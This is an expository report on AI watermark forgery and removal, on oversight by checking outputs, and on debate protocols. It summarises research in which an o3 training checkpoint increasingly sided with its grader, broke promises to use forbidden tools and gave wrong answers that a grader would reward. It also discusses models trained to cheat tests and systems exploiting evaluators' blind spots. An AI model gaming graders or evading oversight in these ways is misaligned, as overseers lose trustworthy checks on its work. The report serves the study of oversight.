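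If a detector accepts edited texts, someone might write a harmful text that it accepts and blame the model's owner. A low false positive rate doesn't prevent this, because it covers only texts written independently of the key, and a forger may have studied marked outputs or the detector. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) therefore requires the detector to accept a text from an efficient adversary if it is close to part of an output that the adversary received from the marked model (robustness), and to reject it otherwise (unforgeability).

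They construct such schemes in both secret-key and public versions, but only for changes that substitute tokens. An extra feature, *recoverability*, lets the detector return the original passage. If someone changes "this mushroom is poisonous" to "this mushroom is delicious", the new text is still close enough to the original that the detector attributes it to the model, but the recovered passage shows that the model wrote "poisonous".

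These guarantees don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the attacker in that theorem may change the original as much as needed to remove the watermark. Lin and colleagues don't need a quality oracle because their guarantees don't cover rewrites that are far from the original.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, instead assume a weaker adversary, citing the theorem of Zhang and colleagues as a reason to limit what the adversary knows about good text. Their watermark is for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. The owner adds a small random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary, which makes some tokens slightly more likely. A detector can find the pattern in the weights, or in about 300 tokens of text.

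The remover has the marked model but doesn't know the original, which the definition treats as ideal. Christ and colleagues assume that, to the remover, the original is equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked model. Under this assumption, the remover has to make much larger changes than the owner did. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, they are nearly √n times as large for a vocabulary of n tokens, or about 224 times for 50,000 tokens. In their tests, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had dropped to 0 out of 100.

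The proof for text covers only attempts to remove the watermark by altering the same scores that the owner altered. It also measures quality by distance from the original model, so a very different model that wrote equally well would count as a failure.

### Who may consult the quality oracle

These definitions differ in who has access to Q, or to some other measure of quality. An owner with access can generate many outputs and release a good one with a strong signal. *Disappearing Ink* tests an idealised scheme of this kind, which generates 500 programs per task, keeps those that pass the benchmark's tests and returns the one with the strongest signal. The scheme solved 158 of 164 tasks, and its detector scored marked programs above ordinary ones 97% of the time. Rewriting the marked programs reduced that to 51%. Access to a good measure of quality improved the outputs and the signal, but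 didn't make the watermark harder to remove.

| Who may consult Q | What this makes possible | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Proofs that a watermark survives bounded changes, as in Lin and colleagues | No protection against a good text that is far from the original |
| The owner | Choosing good outputs that carry a strong signal | No protection against removal by itself |
| The detector | Setting aside poor outputs before looking for a signal | No escape from the impossibility theorem |
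| The remover | The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues | Needs the premises about small changes and false positives |
| Only the referee who decides whether removal succeeded | Strong watermarks under other limits on the remover, as in Christ and colleagues | Depends on what the remover really doesn't know |

Giving the detector more access doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the proof relies only on the detector's false positive rate and not on how it works. A successful remover's output is good by definition, so filtering out poor texts wouldn't catch it.

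The proof requires the remover to have access to Q, unless small changes always preserve quality. But real removers can judge the outputs themselves, even if a definition assumes they don't have Q. Anyone who can read an essay has at least a rough idea of whether a change has made it worse.

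## Overseeing a system by checking its outputs

Someone who relies on an AI system to write a hospital's software or do original research can tolerate far fewer wrong judgments about quality than someone stripping a watermark from an essay. Many researchers still hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves through an *oversight scheme*, in which a person or a trusted system judges the outputs. They argue that evaluating work is easier than producing it, so a supervisor can reject a system's bad work without being able to do the work well themselves.

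The argument needs three premises:

1. An efficient check exists for the tasks that matter.
2. The check works on outputs that someone, or some training process, has selected for passing it, as well as on typical ones.
3. What the check covers includes everything people care about.

Software tests can fail as a check in three ways. For a property such as security, there may be no set of tests that can settle whether a program has it. Where good tests exist, a programmer who has seen them can write a program that returns the expected answers and does nothing else. And a program that passes every test without cheating may still send users' data to strangers, because no test covers that.

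### Leike's argument about research

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2023) points out that AI systems keep getting better at hard tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with them. At some point, training on human ratings should start to fail.

Leike's remedy assumes that evaluation is easier than generation, which he says "holds across many, many domains". His examples include the belief that P ≠ NP, sports (spectators can see who is winning without playing well) and smartphones (buyers can choose one without being able to build one). He grants that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he claims that the principle is true "for academic research, including alignment research". Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people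 intend.

The sports and smartphone examples give that claim limited support. A match has a score, and a phone only has to suit its buyer, but a research paper can persuade its readers and still be wrong. Leike's stronger argument is that evaluators can have help. A reviewer may miss a bug in a large program, but if a second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, the reviewer can confirm it quickly.

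Leike arranges tasks in levels according to how much help people need to evaluate them. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks alone. For level two, they need an assistant that has learned only from level-one tasks, and for level three, one that has learned from level two. Level-two research would have no flaws that people could confirm once someone pointed them out. Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research of this kind, and thinks that research at level two would accomplish a great deal.

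Leike proposes a randomised trial to find out whether assistance works. Experimenters take a real answer, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show each evaluator only one of them, with or without an assistant. Flaws planted on purpose may be easier to find than natural ones. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model, though Leike describes the effect as still fairly subtle.

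He also says it is hard to know when to trust the assistants at the higher levels, because they do work that people can't check directly. A system might also learn to recognise tasks that are too hard for its evaluators and act without constraint on those.

Leike has elsewhere distinguished a strong version of his claim from a weaker one. The strong version, which he thinks is probably false, is that unaided people can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance for both tasks are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

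### Wentworth's household goods

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people are much worse at checking than this argument requires. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. He expects that most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator, are bad in ways he hasn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a buyer can tell at once that a chair is comfortable, but may never connect it with the sore neck that comes after months of use.

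Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't fully understand their own goals and can't tell which features of the work matter. He still sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most of this work to AI, but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

Some readers replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano. They said Christiano thinks that checking is typically easier than producing and that this matters for AI risk, but does not claim that checking is easy in general. He considers it hard, for example, to tell whether someone is good at their job. Other readers objected to the household examples. They argued that anyone can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, and that a product with hidden faults may still be far better than anything its buyer could build. One suggested that the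 fair comparison is between evaluating something and producing something equally complex.

In these replies, the critics mostly argue that easy checks exist, while Wentworth's examples concern what those checks miss, so both sides can be right about the chair. Wentworth answered that a single hard-to-check property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it. People can delegate everything that is easy to check, and the hard property then becomes the main obstacle. His critics would have to show that alignment research has no such property, or that evaluators could learn to check it. Wentworth considers his general claim testable, but says testing it would take a lot of work because it means researching many ordinary products in depth.

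In an online exchange with Wentworth, Christiano said that fooling an evaluator is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth countered that, of all possible ten-page proposals that look good to an evaluator, only a tiny fraction are good. Christiano pointed out that the same is true of proposals written by people, and argued that an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill must be missing something.

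### What a fallible judge lets through

How well checking works for a trained system depends on the share of good outputs among those it produces and on the judge's error rates. The counting argument would be decisive if the system picked its proposals at random from all possible documents, but a trained system doesn't do that.

The judge from the start of the report accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. When 10% of the outputs are good, half of the outputs it accepts are good. When only 1% are good, it accepts 0.9% of all outputs correctly and 9.9% wrongly, so only about 8% of the accepted outputs are good. The table gives the share of accepted outputs that are good under three arrangements.

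| Good outputs among those produced | One judge | Three judges with independent errors, all of whom must accept | One judge who accepts half of the bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% | 64% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 17% |
| 1% | 8% | 88% | 2% |

A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as tasks get harder and good outputs become rarer. If only 1% of outputs are good, the judge must accept no more than about one in 1,000 bad outputs for 90% of the outputs it accepts to be good.

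Requiring all three judges to accept an output helps a great deal. It also rejects 27% of good outputs, but this matters little if the system can produce more. However, the calculation is valid only if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If all three miss the same flaws, the second and third judges add nothing.

### When training selects for passing

The 10% error rate also applies only to the mix of bad outputs it was measured on. Suppose a system makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and the judge always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. The judge then accepts 10% of bad outputs. If training against this judge removes the nine kinds it catches, every remaining bad output is of the tenth kind, and the judge accepts all of them, although it has not changed.

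In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The trained model could do what its developers intended, or it could do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The outputs look alike in both cases as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the grader and the developers disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about.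 The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late stages. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This tendency to side with the grader clearly grew on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other tests that the researchers examined closely.

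In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can then complete its task only by using it. Some documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others stated the reverse. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
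|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the late model nearly always keeps its word. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since these versions had no safety training. They also measure how the model responds to its beliefs about a grader, rather than how often it gets bad work past one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, includes a case closer to getting bad work past a grader. A user asked for a random odd number, but the late model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

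Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on their tests. On one coding-style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### A proof of 17 million lines

One response is to ask for outputs that come with a certificate, which makes a check reliable regardless of who produced the output or why. A recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language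 in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Someone reading one line of the proof per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish. The computer checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by Lean's rules, so the argument's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result. Training a system to pass this check would therefore teach it to write valid proofs, unless the system found a fault in the checking software.

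The check covers the theorem exactly as the Lean file states it. People still have to confirm that this formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is manageable because the conjecture is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. The check doesn't show why the theorem is true. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the first, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A reader of the shorter version would still have to work out which ideas matter.

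Formal statements often differ slightly from what their authors wrote elsewhere. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) checked one of their main theorems in Lean. The formal version uses a different source of randomness and different constants from the printed one, and the authors advise readers to trust the formal constants. Such differences are harmless when the authors point them out, but Lean can't detect them because it checks only the formal version.

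The difficulty is much greater when nobody can write the statement. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him according to his long-term values. A computer could check every step, but he would have to judge whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to do that. He also says that writing a formal specification for software can take as much work as writing the software. Another participant replies that nobody has turned choosing a refrigerator into a computational problem, so it isn't a hard computational problem.

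### Debate

When a question can't be stated formally, people have to help check the answer. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one wins. The person only has to evaluate the point that decides the dispute, rather than all the work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a simple protocol for two AI systems, called Alice and Bob:

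1. Alice writes out every step of the work.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, or accepts the result.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

If Alice's result is wrong, Bob can go through her steps and find one that fails, which he can't do if her work is correct. For any task of T steps, some of which may call for human judgment, an honest debater needs computing time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with T. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

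*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the record the judge has to read. For a computation with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three give its claimed output and its two inputs.

Human judgments are less predictable than logic gates, so the 2023 paper also covers judges who disagree. Suppose Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw she predicts 75% of raters would recognise. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

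This version requires that small changes in the raters' opinions have a limited effect on the final answer. If every opinion shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the work, though it can still be enormous. With K = 1 and the paper's constants, Alice's prediction must be accurate to within about 0.17 percentage points, and testing that takes about 20 million judgments. An honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

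### Flaws that neither side can find

The protocol also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large research project, this could take far more work than the research itself. In a *recursive* debate, Alice instead splits her claim into a few smaller claims, and Bob challenges one of them. Alice then splits that one, and they repeat the process until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. Because Alice splits only the claims Bob challenges, she never has to write out most of the argument.

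This saving creates an opportunity for cheating. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims about the intervals is false. He can't find out which one without factoring the number, which is impractical, and Alice doesn't know either. This is an *obfuscated argument*, and people have produced such arguments in experiments that weren't intended to study them.

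Bob's task is easier if he only has to estimate probabilities. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice then earns a reward only if she picks out a wrong estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, which she can't reliably do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough estimates with somewhat more computing power than Alice. However, the power he needs grows with 2^(3q) for q claims, a factor of about a billion for ten claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

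The first version of this theorem was wrong because its definition of a stable argument was faulty. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors. They also worked on a newer protocol that gives stronger guarantees.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice names 66 papers that she says support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. But if Alice names only 50 papers, a single false statement could change the result, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%.

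The protocol therefore penalises arguments that depend on too few facts:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Both sides have agreed on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If Alice's claim is false, the best random choice gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
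3. Otherwise Bob makes that random choice, and Alice has to defend her answer in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 repetitions catch a false answer 99% of the time. Each repetition needs one human judgment. Splitting every claim into 99 parts for three rounds would instead give about 970,000 claims to judge. An honest Alice never loses if she can answer all the smaller claims and can split them within the limit. These guarantees hold for each individual question and against any strategy, so neither side gains by departing from honest play.

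Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and has no other information about how they judge. In the example, if every step has a sensitivity of 4, such a protocol needs at least 63 judgments to be right 99% of the time.

The limit on sensitivity excludes some true claims. If a program has 1,000 parts and is secure only if all of them are, the claim that it is secure has a sensitivity of 1,000. If just one part is insecure, Bob's random choice could have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. A mathematical proof also fails if any step does, but a computer can check every step. Debate of this kind is better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

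A similar condition can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They study conclusions that stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind them is wrong. If that share is 5%, a system can defend a false conclusion only by misreporting more than 5% of the judgments, and 60 random checks would catch at least one misreported judgment about 95% of the time. The full protocols also use interactive proofs and, in some versions, cryptography to verify that the system asked the right questions.

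All these results assume that the final human answer is correct, or at least correct on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with judges who are consistently wrong about some questions. Li and colleagues write that experiments with language models have so far given some evidence that debate helps certain weaker models judge more accurately.

### Facts the judge cannot see

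A debater can direct the judge's attention to a fact, but only if somebody in the debate has it. Whether a summary is good may depend on why the user wants it, and the request may not say. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how much such missing information matters. The *reliability ceiling* of a task is

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input removes.

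Suppose an office has 64 reports and needs a different summary of each one for each of four equally common purposes. Identifying the right summary takes 8 bits, 6 for the report and 2 for the purpose. A request that names only the report supplies 6 of them, so R* is 75%. R* differs from the success rate, because a model that writes perfectly but has to guess the purpose produces the right summary only 25% of the time. A judge who sees only the request and the summary also can't tell which of the four versions the user needs.

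Majumdar divides the missing 25% into a *resolvable* part, which more context could supply, and a *subjective* part, which has no settled answer. If the user can state the purpose, the whole gap is resolvable and the ceiling rises to 100%. If one of the two missing bits is a matter of taste that nobody could specify, the ceiling rises only to 87.5%. He proves that more context never lowers the ceiling, and that context about the resolvable part can't raise it by more than the size of that part.

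As evidence, he compares the best scores on a range of benchmarks. On most writing tests, they have levelled off well below the maximum, but where they have levelled off on mathematics tests, they are nearly perfect. That fits the theory, though unreliable grading of the writing tests could produce the same pattern.

Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" when the input determines the output, but such a task can be hard to check. For example, a program's code and input determine whether it halts, yet no algorithm can decide this in every case. Tasks with many right answers can still be easy to check, and for these he treats outputs that pass the same test as equivalent, which requires that a test be available.

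The judge may also have less information than the system. If a long conversation makes the purpose of a summary clear but the judge sees only the final request, the judge may prefer a general summary to the one the user needs. Training on those verdicts would teach the model to ignore the purpose. Showing the judge the conversation or asking the user would solve this problem. Neither would help with Wentworth's refrigerator, because the missing information is about the buyer's own long-term values, and the buyer can't supply it either.
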